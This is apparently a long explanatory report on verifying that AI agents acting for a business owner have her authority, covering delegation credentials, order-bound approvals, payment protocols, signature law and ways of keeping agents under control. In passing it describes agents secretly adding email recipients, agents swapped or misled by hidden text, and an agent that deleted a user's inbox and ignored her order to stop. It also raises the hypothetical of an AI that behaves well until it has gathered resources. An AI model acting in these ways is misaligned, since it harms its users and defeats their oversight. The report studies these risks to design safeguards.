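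The agent itself may also change. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026) point out that someone can register an agent properly, build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model inside it. The key stays the same, so the supplier notices nothing. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a record of the model it is supposed to run. Even an honest upgrade by the company that runs Maria's agent can mean that the software signing in June isn't the software she tried in March.

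A longer chain of agents has more points where verification can fail. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. If the purchasing agent had passed the job through a translation service that signs nothing, the contract agent's signature would be valid but could be traced back only to the translation service.

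### What exists outside the papers

Some of these designs are running services and others are only documents.

| Design | Where the chain begins | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | An account with a login provider | Published in 2020 |
| Extension by South and colleagues | The same, with a separate identity for the agent | Research proposal |
| HDP | A key held by the issuer | Public software kit and an individual's IETF draft |
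| KYA-OS | A principal's signed delegation credential | Specification still in development |
| AgentKit | A unique person without a name | In use at several online services |
| Verified Human Root Attestation | A person who passed a biometric check | An individual's IETF draft |

AgentKit is the only system in the table that both ties agents to a verified human and already has services relying on it. Those services mostly use it to ration free trials, where a mistake costs a few cents. World now wants banks to use AgentKit too, and has bundled it with its app and Zoom feature, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). A shortage of verified people may limit AgentKit sooner than a shortage of uses, since Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to convince everyday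 internet users to sign up.

Anyone can download working code for HDP, but that doesn't show that any supplier accepts its tokens. Its IETF draft dates from March 2026. Such drafts last six months at most, so that version would have lapsed by October unless Dalugoda renewed it. In March 2026, the identity company Vouched donated KYA-OS, the credential that DIF compares to a power of attorney. DIF says a task force is still working on it.

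Signed requests of any kind were rare until recently. Dalugoda cites the *2025 AI Agent Index*, which found that one of 30 agent products, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. That count is already old, and payment companies have since introduced signed mandates for purchases. But a signed request from an agent product identifies the product, so Maria's supplier would still need a grant from Maria, a way to verify her key and software that can process both. A small supplier without that software could ask her to sign a one-page power of attorney that includes the agent's public key and the limits of the agent's authority, then call her on a number from the company register to confirm it.

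## How can a counterparty check that the person approved this particular act?

Maria's delegation credential is a standing grant, so it covers an 18,000 euro payment whether or not she knows about it. But if the payment is for boxes printed with her logo, the supplier couldn't sell them to anyone else, so it would like to know that she agreed to this particular order.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions that an approval must meet to protect against a misbehaving agent. It must commit to exactly the action that is carried out, and someone who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval. A code typed into the agent's chat window can fail both conditions.

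### Tying the approval to one order

Maria's device would usually meet the commitment condition by signing a hash of all the order details that matter. Here the supplier's system would write out those details in a fixed sequence.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Payer | Maria's firm |
| Payee and account | The supplier, account ending 4471 |
| Amount | 18,000.00 EUR |
| Contract | Hash of the contract file |
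| One-time number | 582913 |
| Valid until | 5 p.m. today |

It then computes

digest = H(payer, payee, account, amount, hash of contract, one-time number, expiry).

Suppose the digest begins with 7c1e. Maria's phone shows her the details, she approves, and the phone signs the digest. Before printing any boxes, the supplier recomputes the digest from the order it is about to fill and checks her signature against the result.

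If someone has changed one digit so that the order now says 19,000 euros, the new digest might begin with b05a. Maria signed a digest beginning with 7c1e, so the check fails. It also fails if the account number has been changed to end in 4472, or if the contract now runs for two years instead of one. The supplier can tell from the digest that this isn't the order she signed, but not what changed.

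The one-time number prevents replays because the supplier accepts it only once. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) at eBay simulated attempts to reuse an approval or redirect it to another merchant. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of them. When the researchers added one-time numbers and tied each approval to a merchant, agent and task, the verifier stopped all of them and took about 4 milliseconds per request. The perfect score isn't surprising, because they chose attacks that their verifier was built to stop. The more useful result is that each measure stopped attacks that the other missed. An honest agent can also reuse an approval by accident if it resends a payment after its connection drops.

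Both sides also have to write the details exactly the same way. A person reads 18000, 18,000.00 and 18.000,00 as the same amount, but each gives a different digest. Kodathala and colleagues found a problem of this kind in a Microsoft design for agent approvals, where three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. This error is at least safe, because it would lead the supplier to reject a genuine approval rather than accept a false one.

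### What a passkey reports

Maria would probably sign with a passkey, a key pair that her phone, computer or USB security key creates for one website. Under the WebAuthn standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the website sends a challenge, normally a random number, and the device signs it together with the site's address and some data about the signing. A site that wants approval of one order can put the digest in the challenge.

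The signed data include two yes-or-no flags.

| Flag | What it reports | What the supplier still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| User present | Somebody touched the device or did something similar | Who it was |
| User verified | The device accepted a PIN, fingerprint or face | Whether it was Maria's |

The "user verified" flag means that the device matched a fingerprint or PIN to one its owner had stored on it. The website never sees either, and W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) says that the flag gives it no "concrete identification of the user". The flag indicates only that the same user was there as on earlier occasions, and that user may be several people who share a PIN or have all enrolled their fingerprints. If the warehouse manager knows Maria's PIN, his approvals look just like hers. The supplier therefore has to establish that the passkey is Maria's when she registers it.

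By default, a website requests verification but doesn't require it, so a security key without a PIN or fingerprint reader can reply after a simple touch. A supplier that needs more than a touch should require verification and check the flag in each reply that shows whether it happened.

Neither flag is evidence that anyone read the order. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, which a touch sensor can't detect.

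The flags are also only as reliable as the device that sets them. The standard allows passkeys to exist entirely in software or on a server, and many people's passkeys are copied between their devices. A website can request attestation, a signed statement about what kind of device made the key, and accept only the kinds it trusts. This may become more important as agents start using passkeys themselves, because a website that treats every passkey signature as a sign of a person could then be wrong. The password manager company Dashlane said in the FIDO Alliance's announcement of its work on agents that it was working towards letting agents use passkeys securely.

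### When the agent runs on Maria's own computer

Passkeys protect Maria well against a thief in another country who has her password, but much less against a program on her own laptop. An agent running there may be able to open the approval page and start the request. If the passkey is ordinary software that the agent can reach, it may be able to answer the request too. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that such a passkey is not independent of the agent.

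A fingerprint reader is better because the agent can't touch it. But the agent may still control what is on the screen when Maria uses the reader. The passkey signs the challenge without displaying it, so she could see an order for 18,000 euros while her device signed one for 19,000.

Many agents have a simpler approval step, in which the program pauses until somebody clicks "approve". Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits that developers use to build agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the agent was held to the action the person approved. Three carried out exactly that action, one did so with a gap, and four allowed the action to change between the click and its execution. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the toolkits produced a signed record that an outsider could check. If an agent built this way tells the supplier that Maria approved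 the order, the evidence is an unsigned entry in the agent's own files. A developer can add the missing protections, but the supplier can't tell whether they did.

### Rules for payments

For years, European law has required something close to the digest for remote payments, called dynamic linking. The code that authenticates the payer must be specific to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. If Maria pays from her banking app, the app shows her the supplier's name and 18,000 euros, and her fingerprint releases a code that works only for that amount and payee.

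The rule doesn't cover the contract, so a code for the right amount is no evidence that Maria agreed to a one-year term. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) adds that dynamic linking doesn't deal with single use or running budgets. The code goes to Maria's bank, so the supplier only sees the money arrive and has to trust that the bank showed her the right details.

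Ordinary passkeys have no agreed way of showing payment details. Under a newer web standard, W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), the browser itself shows the payee and the amount and includes them in the data that the passkey signs. A dishonest shop's web page can't bypass this display. The standard was still a draft in July 2026, and it guards against websites, which is a different problem from an agent that controls the whole computer.

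The technical specification for payments with the EU's digital identity wallets requires the data on the consent screen to be identical to the data the user signs, according to *Payment Authorisation in EUDI Wallets*, from the wallet company iGrant.io.

### Google's protocol, with Maria there and without her

Google's AP2 uses signed records called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an order with the human present would go like this:

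1. The agent settles the order, and the supplier signs the finished checkout.
2. The agent prepares one mandate for the purchase and one for the payment. Both contain a hash of that checkout.
3. A "Trusted Surface", meaning a screen that no language model may operate, shows Maria the details. She approves, and the mandates are signed.
4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate, and the supplier checks that the purchase mandate contains the hash of the checkout it signed.

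Nobody can move Maria's payment mandate to another order, because that order has a different hash.

If Maria won't be present when the agent places an order, "open" mandates record the limits she approves beforehand and the agent's public key. The supplier receives these mandates with the order the agent has signed. Together they form a short delegation chain, which gives the supplier evidence that Maria authorised the agent to act within those limits, but not that she approved this particular order.

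Even with the human present, the signature may be a company's rather than Maria's. AP2 accepts either the user's credential or the key of an agent provider on a trusted list. In the second case, the company signs to say that Maria approved, and the supplier relies on that company. AP2 also lets one company fill several roles, so the firm that runs her agent could also run the screen. A supplier that receives a mandate should therefore find out whose key signed it.

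Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rated eight as high. Most of the danger they describe comes before anyone signs, when false information from merchants can shape the mandate the user approves. In one demonstration, a shopper who wanted to spend at most 50 dollars paid 80, and every signature was valid. They recommend that the screen show the exact maximum and indicate if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and that the signature cover only what the screen displayed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested an earlier version, similarly found that AP2 enforces correct cryptography but can't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is true.

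Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's signed limits withstood every attack on binding they ran. The weak point was a sample approval card. It showed a name chosen by the merchant, while the mandate was tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same to Maria.

None of this is evidence of how AP2 performs in use. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed at the time of their study, which came out in August 2026.

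The other large payment and AI companies have schemes of their own, but these do different jobs.

| Scheme | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 (Google) | Records approval of an order, or of limits that cover it | Version 0.2 since April, standardisation under way at FIDO |
| Verifiable Intent (Mastercard, with Google) | Lets users authorise and control what an agent does, and works with AP2 | Contributed to FIDO in April |
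| Trusted Agent Protocol (Visa) | Authenticates the agent to the merchant | Published by Visa |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Standardises how an agent checks out at a shop | Published by the two companies |

Only AP2 and Verifiable Intent deal mainly with what the user agreed to. In April, the FIDO Alliance said that its payments group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, would base specifications for agent payments on both. The supplier may eventually have one format to check instead of several, but it is too early to expect every customer's agent to provide it.

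### Checking again just before the money moves

Even when an approval is correctly bound to an order, the payment system could send the bank a different instruction. The Authority Protocol, which the company ChainIT describes in *Provable Authority*, is meant to prevent this by using the same digest from start to finish.

Suppose Maria lets her agent pay known suppliers up to 5,000 euros on its own. If the payee is new, the account has changed or the amount is larger, the system asks for her approval. She sees the details, passes a biometric check and approves the digest of this one payment. Her approval doesn't widen the agent's limits for later payments. The system then issues a single-use credential. The software that connects to the bank rebuilds the digest from the instruction it is about to send, and stops if it differs from the one Maria approved.

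Tying the approval to a digest of the payment details would catch a common fraud in which someone changes a supplier's bank details after a manager has approved the invoice. Changing the account number changes the digest, so the old approval no longer counts. If the connection fails during payment, the software has to find out whether the payment went through before it tries again.

ChainIT sells this technology and reports no measurements, so its paper is evidence of a sensible design but not of how well it works. ChainIT concedes that the protocol can't prevent fraud when the authorised person is colluding or has been deceived about the payee or the purpose. Its claim that the person approves "the instruction, not a screen" is too optimistic, because Maria can't read a digest and knows the instruction only from what a screen shows her. If the screen is false, she will approve the digest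 of an instruction she has never seen.

### The Bybit theft

This happened on 21 February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept a large reserve in a wallet that required several people to approve any withdrawal. The signers used an interface made by an outside company, Safe. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's machine and planted their own code in the interface.

The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer. According to *Intent-Bound Authorization*, the transaction they signed replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The attackers then emptied the wallet. Estimates of the loss range from 1.4 to 1.5 billion US dollars, and *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) calls it the largest single cryptocurrency theft to date. *RiskTagger* (2025) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

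The signatures were genuine, and the signers were the right people, were present, and had the authority to approve transfers. Each signature was also bound to the exact transaction that went through, so a check for digits altered after signing would have found nothing. Five of the six claims could have been true, or close to it, but the claim of approval was false because the signers had agreed to something else.

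Requiring several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same interface. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that any given screen is compromised. If three people approve on screens that fail independently, the chance that all three see a false transaction is one in a million, but if they all use the same software, it is one in a hundred, the same as for one person. A firm that wants two directors to approve large contracts should therefore have them review each contract on different systems.

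*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* notes that auditors had examined the wallet's underlying program but not the approval interface. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) found that Bybit did too little independent checking of what a transaction would do before people approved it. Both point to the same mistake of protecting the signature much more carefully than the display.

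### Making the display as trustworthy as the signature

One remedy is a signing device with its own small screen, so the user can check that the transaction on the device matches the one on the computer before confirming it. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains that without this screen, an attacker who controls the computer can make it show a genuine transaction while the device signs a false one.

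The comparison works only if the user can understand what the device shows. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), cryptocurrency wallets often show only fragments of a transaction, such as an amount and an address, and people approve signatures they can't interpret, which is called blind signing. A second screen wouldn't help Maria much if it showed only code. *Intent-Bound Authorization* proposes that several independent signing systems each work out what a transaction would do, and that operations such as replacing the wallet's program go through a separate procedure. Signers who expected a transfer would then have had a good chance of noticing they were approving something else.

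Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of the displayed text matters. In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly copied in somebody else. The researchers gave the approval request to 15 language models, since some systems now use models as approvers. All 15 approved when they read the agent's description of the email, but all 15 refused when they read a card that a separate program had generated from the email's actual recipients. Across all the attacks in this part of the study, the share that the models caught rose from 30 percent with the agent's descriptions to 98 percent with the generated cards.

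The card also led the models to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests, although most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The study shows that an approver can't catch what the description leaves out, which applies to people as much as to models. No people took part, though, so it doesn't show how often Maria would notice a false payee. In the experiments, showing the card on a second device was no better than showing it on the agent's own computer, as long as a trusted program produced it. A separate phone should therefore matter mainly when an attacker controls the whole computer.

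A good display is fairly easy to design for the 18,000 euro payment. Maria needs to see the amount, the payee's registered name and the account number on a phone her agent can't control, and the phone should take all three from the data it is about to sign. The contract is harder because few people will read twenty pages on a phone, so the screen will probably show a summary. If her agent wrote that summary, she is approving her agent's description, even though the signature covers every word of the contract. The supplier can reduce the risk by putting the price, duration and cancellation terms into separate fields that the phone displays and signs along with the file.

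The supplier still can't see Maria's screen. For an order this size, it could call her back and have her read the details from her phone, including the length of the contract. If they differ from the order the supplier received, it shouldn't start printing, even if her signature is valid.

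## When an agent signs, whose act is it in law?

Suppose Maria's agent signs a supply contract she has never seen, using powers she gave it. The contract will usually still bind her firm, because courts mostly look at what the other side could reasonably understand from a party's words and conduct. People also routinely commit themselves to terms they haven't read. The supplier will find it harder to show that the agent's signature counts as Maria's.

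### Contracts that no person has read

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute for the US states, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a post by the law firm Proskauer.

Section 14 contains the main rule. Under West Virginia's version, published by the state legislature as *Automated transaction*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form one with a person, such as a clerk at the supplier. Under Ohio's version, available on the legal database Trellis, ordinary contract law determines the terms.

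Section 14 stops Maria from arguing that there is no contract because no human took part, but it doesn't show that the program was hers. Under section 9, an electronic signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The supplier can prove this in any way, including by showing how reliable a security procedure is. A delegation credential or a call to Maria would be evidence. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

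The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has written a newer text for countries to adopt, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act something is, Article 7 applies that procedure. Otherwise, it attributes the act to the person who uses the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. Under Article 8, however, the supplier can't rely on an act if Maria couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If her agent orders 500,000 boxes for a firm that has always bought 500, the supplier should ask her before printing them.

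According to the UN Information Service (2024), the commission intends the model law to supplement existing laws on electronic transactions, more than a hundred of which are based on its earlier texts. The model law has no force in a country that hasn't enacted it, but courts have reached similar results without it. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated an airline booking system's automated messages as declarations by the airline, not by the computer.

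Maria and the supplier can also settle this in their first contract, which could provide that any order up to 20,000 euros signed with a certain key counts as hers. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

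### A tool or an agent?

The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody foresaw. Under that view, Maria's software is not legally an agent, although people call it one. The distinction matters most when software exceeds its instructions.

Say Maria set a limit of 20,000 euros and a contract for 25,000 goes out. If a human purchasing manager had signed it, he would have lacked *actual authority*, which covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants him to do. The supplier would then have to show *apparent authority*, meaning that it reasonably believed the manager could sign because of something Maria had said or done, such as paying two earlier invoices of that size without complaint. The manager's own assurance that he could sign wouldn't be enough.

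If the software is only a tool, Maria herself makes the contract, much as if she had mistyped the amount in an email. Her private limit doesn't help her, so the supplier has a somewhat easier case against her than if she had employed a person.

The two views mostly agree again if the supplier received a delegation credential with the 20,000 euro limit in it. The supplier can't reasonably believe that a contract for 25,000 euros is authorised when it holds a document showing otherwise. A supplier that accepts such credentials should therefore have its software read them. Maria has good reason to send one, since a limit that only she knows about protects her much less.

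She can also adopt an unauthorised contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she learns of the order and then sells her goods in the boxes, she will find it hard to reject the contract.

Courts have little experience with agents that choose their own steps. One of the best-known cases on automated trading involved much simpler programs. In 2017, a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency platform Quoine led to trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. The majority reasoned that the programs had only followed fixed rules, so what mattered was what their programmer knew when he wrote them, and he hadn't known that anyone would be trading by mistake. That test is hard to apply to Maria's agent, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to choose this supplier at this price.

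### When the person has to sign

For some acts, the law requires stronger evidence that a particular person signed. The EU's eIDAS regulation distinguishes several kinds of electronic signature, and a name typed at the end of an email can count as a simple one. An *advanced* signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, identify her, and reveal any later change to the document. It must also be made with a signing key that she can, "with a high level of confidence", use under her sole control. A *qualified* signature is an advanced one made with a certified device and backed by a certificate from a supervised provider. Throughout the EU, it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

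If Maria's agent held the key, ran on another company's servers and could sign at any time without her approval, its signatures would probably not be advanced. She would no longer have sole control of the key, because she couldn't be highly confident that nobody else would use it. The regulation doesn't mention AI agents, though, and one could argue that she controls the key because she controls the agent.

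Many people's qualified signing keys are kept on a provider's server. The regulation allows this because the owner has to release each use, for example with a phone and a PIN. If Maria gives her agent the PIN, that safeguard is gone. If the agent prepares the contract and she releases the signature on her phone, the signature can be qualified, but then she has approved the act herself.

The supplier's software would report a valid qualified signature in both cases. Maria would still struggle to object that she had shared her PIN with a machine. Even if a signature fails the stricter tests, under the regulation a court can't reject it as evidence merely because it is electronic or isn't qualified. Most contracts for boxes don't need any particular form, so the main effect of failing those tests is that the supplier has weaker proof.

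A company can use an *electronic seal* instead, which shows that a document came from the company rather than from a named person. The company must control the key for an advanced seal but doesn't need *sole* control, so a seal suits software better than a signature does. An agent could seal Maria's order confirmations, but the seal wouldn't show that any director agreed to them, and it wouldn't replace a personal signature where the law requires one.

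A notary checks the person signing as well as the signing key. Under the uniform rules that many US states follow for remote notarisation, the notary and the signer must see and hear each other live. A notary who doesn't already know the signer needs a witness who does, or two different kinds of identity check. The notary records the session and can refuse to continue if the signer doesn't seem to understand the document or to be acting freely. In Germany, some company documents can be notarised online. The notary compares the signer on the video with the photo stored electronically in the signer's identity document, and reads the deed aloud to the signer.

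| Form | Could an agent with the key satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Simple electronic signature | Yes, if the supplier can attribute it to Maria |
| Advanced signature | Probably not, if the agent can sign without her |
| Qualified signature | Probably not, unless she releases it herself |
| Company seal | Probably, if the company keeps control of the key |
| Remote notarisation | No, she has to appear |

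Appearing before a notary is good evidence of presence and identity, and hearing the whole deed read aloud is better evidence of approval than tapping a phone. A stand-in could still appear with genuine papers, and a convincing live face swap might deceive a notary who relies on the video image. Maria could also have a notary certify the agent's power of attorney once, and the agent could then sign ordinary supply contracts under it. The notarial record would be evidence of her presence and approval on the day she granted the power, but not when the agent signed the later contracts.

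### Does anyone have to disclose the agent?

The supplier might feel differently about the overnight signature if it had known it was negotiating with software. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to design them so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty, and gave the makers of content generators already on the market until December to add machine-readable marks to their output.

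The disclosure duty falls on the company that built Maria's agent, not on Maria. It protects only people, so it doesn't help if the supplier's software reads her emails. A notice that "this message comes from an AI system" also doesn't identify whose system it is.

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It forbids misleading someone into thinking a bot is human if the aim is to deceive them about the content of its messages and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot avoids liability. The law covers public-facing websites and apps, so it may not apply to private emails between two firms. Using an agent that signs its messages "Maria" probably wouldn't break the law either if the order and price are honest, since the law requires an intent to deceive someone about the content.

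The main court fight over undisclosed agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had turned on the assistant, so Amazon couldn't easily block the assistant. In a letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was sending undisclosed agents into customers' accounts after agreeing to stop.

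Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer intrusion. In March 2026 it won a temporary order barring Perplexity's Comet from shopping in its store (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The order was suspended during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled it on 4 August.

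The federal law punishes a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. It concluded that the customer was. The assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity and receives instructions, but on the evidence before the court Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court ruled out the assistant because it was "a tool, not a person". It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

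The ruling fits the view that an agent's act is its user's act, but the supplier shouldn't rely on it too broadly, because the court interpreted only one word in two anti-hacking laws. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and whether different facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant would change the result. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

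Amazon is now trying that route. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove that accusation, the factual basis of the August ruling could change.

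Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate terms "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and seems to store customers' logins. Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Amazon sells its own AI shopping products, so it has a commercial as well as a security interest in keeping rivals out.

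Maria's supplier can copy the useful part by adding terms that require customers to disclose their agents and give each one its own key. If Maria accepted those terms and her agent posed as her, she would be in breach, but the supplier would still have to show what the breach had cost it.

### A registered company for each agent

Disclosure doesn't give the supplier anyone to sue. To address this, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

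The company would act only through cryptographic keys. Maria would register an A-corp, put money into it and give her main agent its master key. That agent could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as one to spend up to 100 euros. A public register would list the company's keys and could list what each may be used for. The supplier would check the signature and the limit against the register, and a contract above the limit would fail. If the contract passed, the company couldn't later argue that one of its agents had acted without authority, because the law would recognise only the company. This would remove most of the dispute over actual and apparent authority.

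Arbel and colleagues call the link from an act to a human "thin identity", which is all Maria's supplier needs. They also want "thick identity", which means telling AI agents apart by their goals so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They expect thick identity to emerge by itself. An agent that controls a company's money has reason to share the keys only with agents that have the same goals, and companies that share them carelessly will lose their money and disappear. This prediction about how future systems will respond to incentives has not yet been tested.

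They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that do business with the public, and require firms to check that an agent is registered. A voluntary scheme would not cover people who never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, or deals in which both sides prefer secrecy.

One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had wishes and fears. The article answers that the software only needs to behave as though it pursues goals. A second objection is that an AI could behave well until it had gathered enough money to do harm. The article replies that a registered company's assets are visible and that courts can seize them. This is true only as long as the AI keeps its assets in the company, and an AI planning serious harm would have good reason to keep them elsewhere. Critics might also fear that AI-run companies would come to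 own much of the economy. The article answers that governments could tax these companies and redistribute the money, and that the gains from AI might otherwise go to a few developers.

The article favours limited liability, which is the weak point for the supplier. If Maria put 5,000 euros into the A-corp and it broke an 18,000 euro contract, the supplier could normally recover at most 5,000. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when they have given a company far too little money, but the supplier would have to sue to find out whether a court would do so. It would do better to check the A-corp's funds first or ask for a deposit.

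The registered owner could also be a stand-in, paid 150 dollars to lend her name. And it isn't clear whether the supplier would learn the owner's name. The proposal requires owners to disclose who they are and changes of ownership to be recorded publicly, but it also compares the credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning more about the holder.

### "My agent did that"

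Blaming the agent is rarely a good defence under present law. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Maria has a better argument if she can show that the act wasn't hers, or that the supplier had reason to doubt that it was.

The likely results under the rules above are these, though courts in different countries could disagree about some of them.

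| What happened | Can the supplier enforce the contract? | Who bears the loss at first? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its limits and Maria never looked | Yes | Maria's firm |
| The agent exceeded a limit that only Maria knew about | Probably | Maria's firm |
| The agent exceeded a limit in a credential the supplier held | No, unless she ratifies it | The supplier |
| The order was so strange that the supplier should have asked | Probably not | The supplier |
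| A rival's hidden text misled the agent | Probably, if the supplier wasn't involved | Maria's firm |
| A former employee's agent used her login | Usually not | The supplier |

The last two rows look alike from outside, since in both a stranger caused Maria's key or login to produce an order she didn't want. But her own agent, acting for her, placed one order, and an impostor placed the other. A court might still hold her to the impostor's orders if she was careless, for example if she knew the former employee had the password and let the supplier go on trusting orders from that account.

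Even if the supplier wins, it may recover less than the 18,000-euro price. Suppose the boxes cost 12,000 euros to make. If Maria rejects a binding contract before printing starts, the supplier saves that cost and loses only its 6,000-euro profit. If she rejects it after printing and the boxes are worth 500 euros as scrap, the supplier loses 17,500 euros. If an impostor placed the order, the supplier has spent 12,000 euros on boxes it can sell for 500, and it can claim the 11,500-euro loss only from the impostor.

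When the loss falls on Maria's firm, she can try to recover it from the company that supplied the agent, but that company's terms may allow her only a small amount. If she pays 20 euros a month and the terms validly limit the company's liability to a year's fees, she can recover at most 240 euros.

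## How could anyone tell that the person is still in control?

A court can hold Maria's firm to an order she had no way of stopping, so her liability doesn't show the supplier whether she is in control. Control is the hardest of the six claims to check, because it has to last for the whole year of the contract and every check described so far covers only one moment. The ability to stop an agent leaves no trace until somebody uses it, and Maria may go for months without needing to. If she loses that ability in the meantime, the supplier won't notice, because the same orders will keep arriving with the same valid signatures.

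The supplier can get further by dividing control into four parts and testing each one.

| Part of control | How Maria could lack it while orders continue |
|---|---|
| She is alive and reachable | She is in hospital |
| She knows what the agent is doing | She hasn't opened its reports since March |
| She can tell it to stop | She has lost the phone she manages it with |
| It would stop if she told it to | It has passed the job to another agent, which never receives her message |

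The fourth part can fail even when the other three hold. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. She was there, could see what was happening and gave the instruction, but a typed instruction is only more text for the model to process. A switch outside the model, such as one that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox, works whatever the model does.

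It may also be unclear whose instruction counts. Chen and colleagues note that standard chat formats put all human input under a single "user" role. If Maria writes "stop" and her warehouse manager writes "carry on", the agent may be unable to tell reliably which of them is in charge.

### Renewing the grant

The simplest mechanism is to make the agent's grant expire quickly and require a new face scan to renew it. The Verified Human Root draft requires a scan only when Maria first issues the grant, so regular renewal would add later checks that the draft lacks.

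Suppose the agent performs *a* acts a day, Maria renews the grant every *T* days, and she loses control at a random moment. On average, half of the current period is still to run, so

average number of acts after she loses control = *a* × *T* ÷ 2.

With 40 acts a day and weekly renewal, that is 40 × 7 ÷ 2 = 140 acts before the grant lapses.

| Renewal | Average acts after control is lost | Most acts possible | Renewals a year |
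|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 600 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Weekly | 140 | 280 | 52 |
| Daily | 20 | 40 | 365 |

Switching from weekly to daily renewal cuts the average from 140 acts to 20, but if each renewal takes a minute, Maria spends about six hours a year on renewals instead of less than one. The interruptions matter more than the lost time. The agent would stop if she spent a day in bed with flu or on a long flight, or if a face scan wrongly rejected her.

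The calculation also assumes that the agent works at its usual pace. If a fault made it perform 400 acts a day, weekly renewal would let through 1,400 on average. Maria can guard against this with a grant that lapses after seven days or 280 acts, whichever comes first. A spending limit is better, because most of the 40 acts are probably emails and price comparisons that do little harm. If each weekly grant covers 1,000 euros and somebody keeps a running total, the agent can't spend more than that before Maria has to renew, however fast it works.

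Renewing the grant shows only that Maria is alive and reachable. She could scan her face every Monday even if she never reads the agent's reports and can no longer open its controls. Expiry also stops the agent only where someone checks the grant, so it could keep sending emails after its power to sign contracts had lapsed.

### Revoking, asking and pausing

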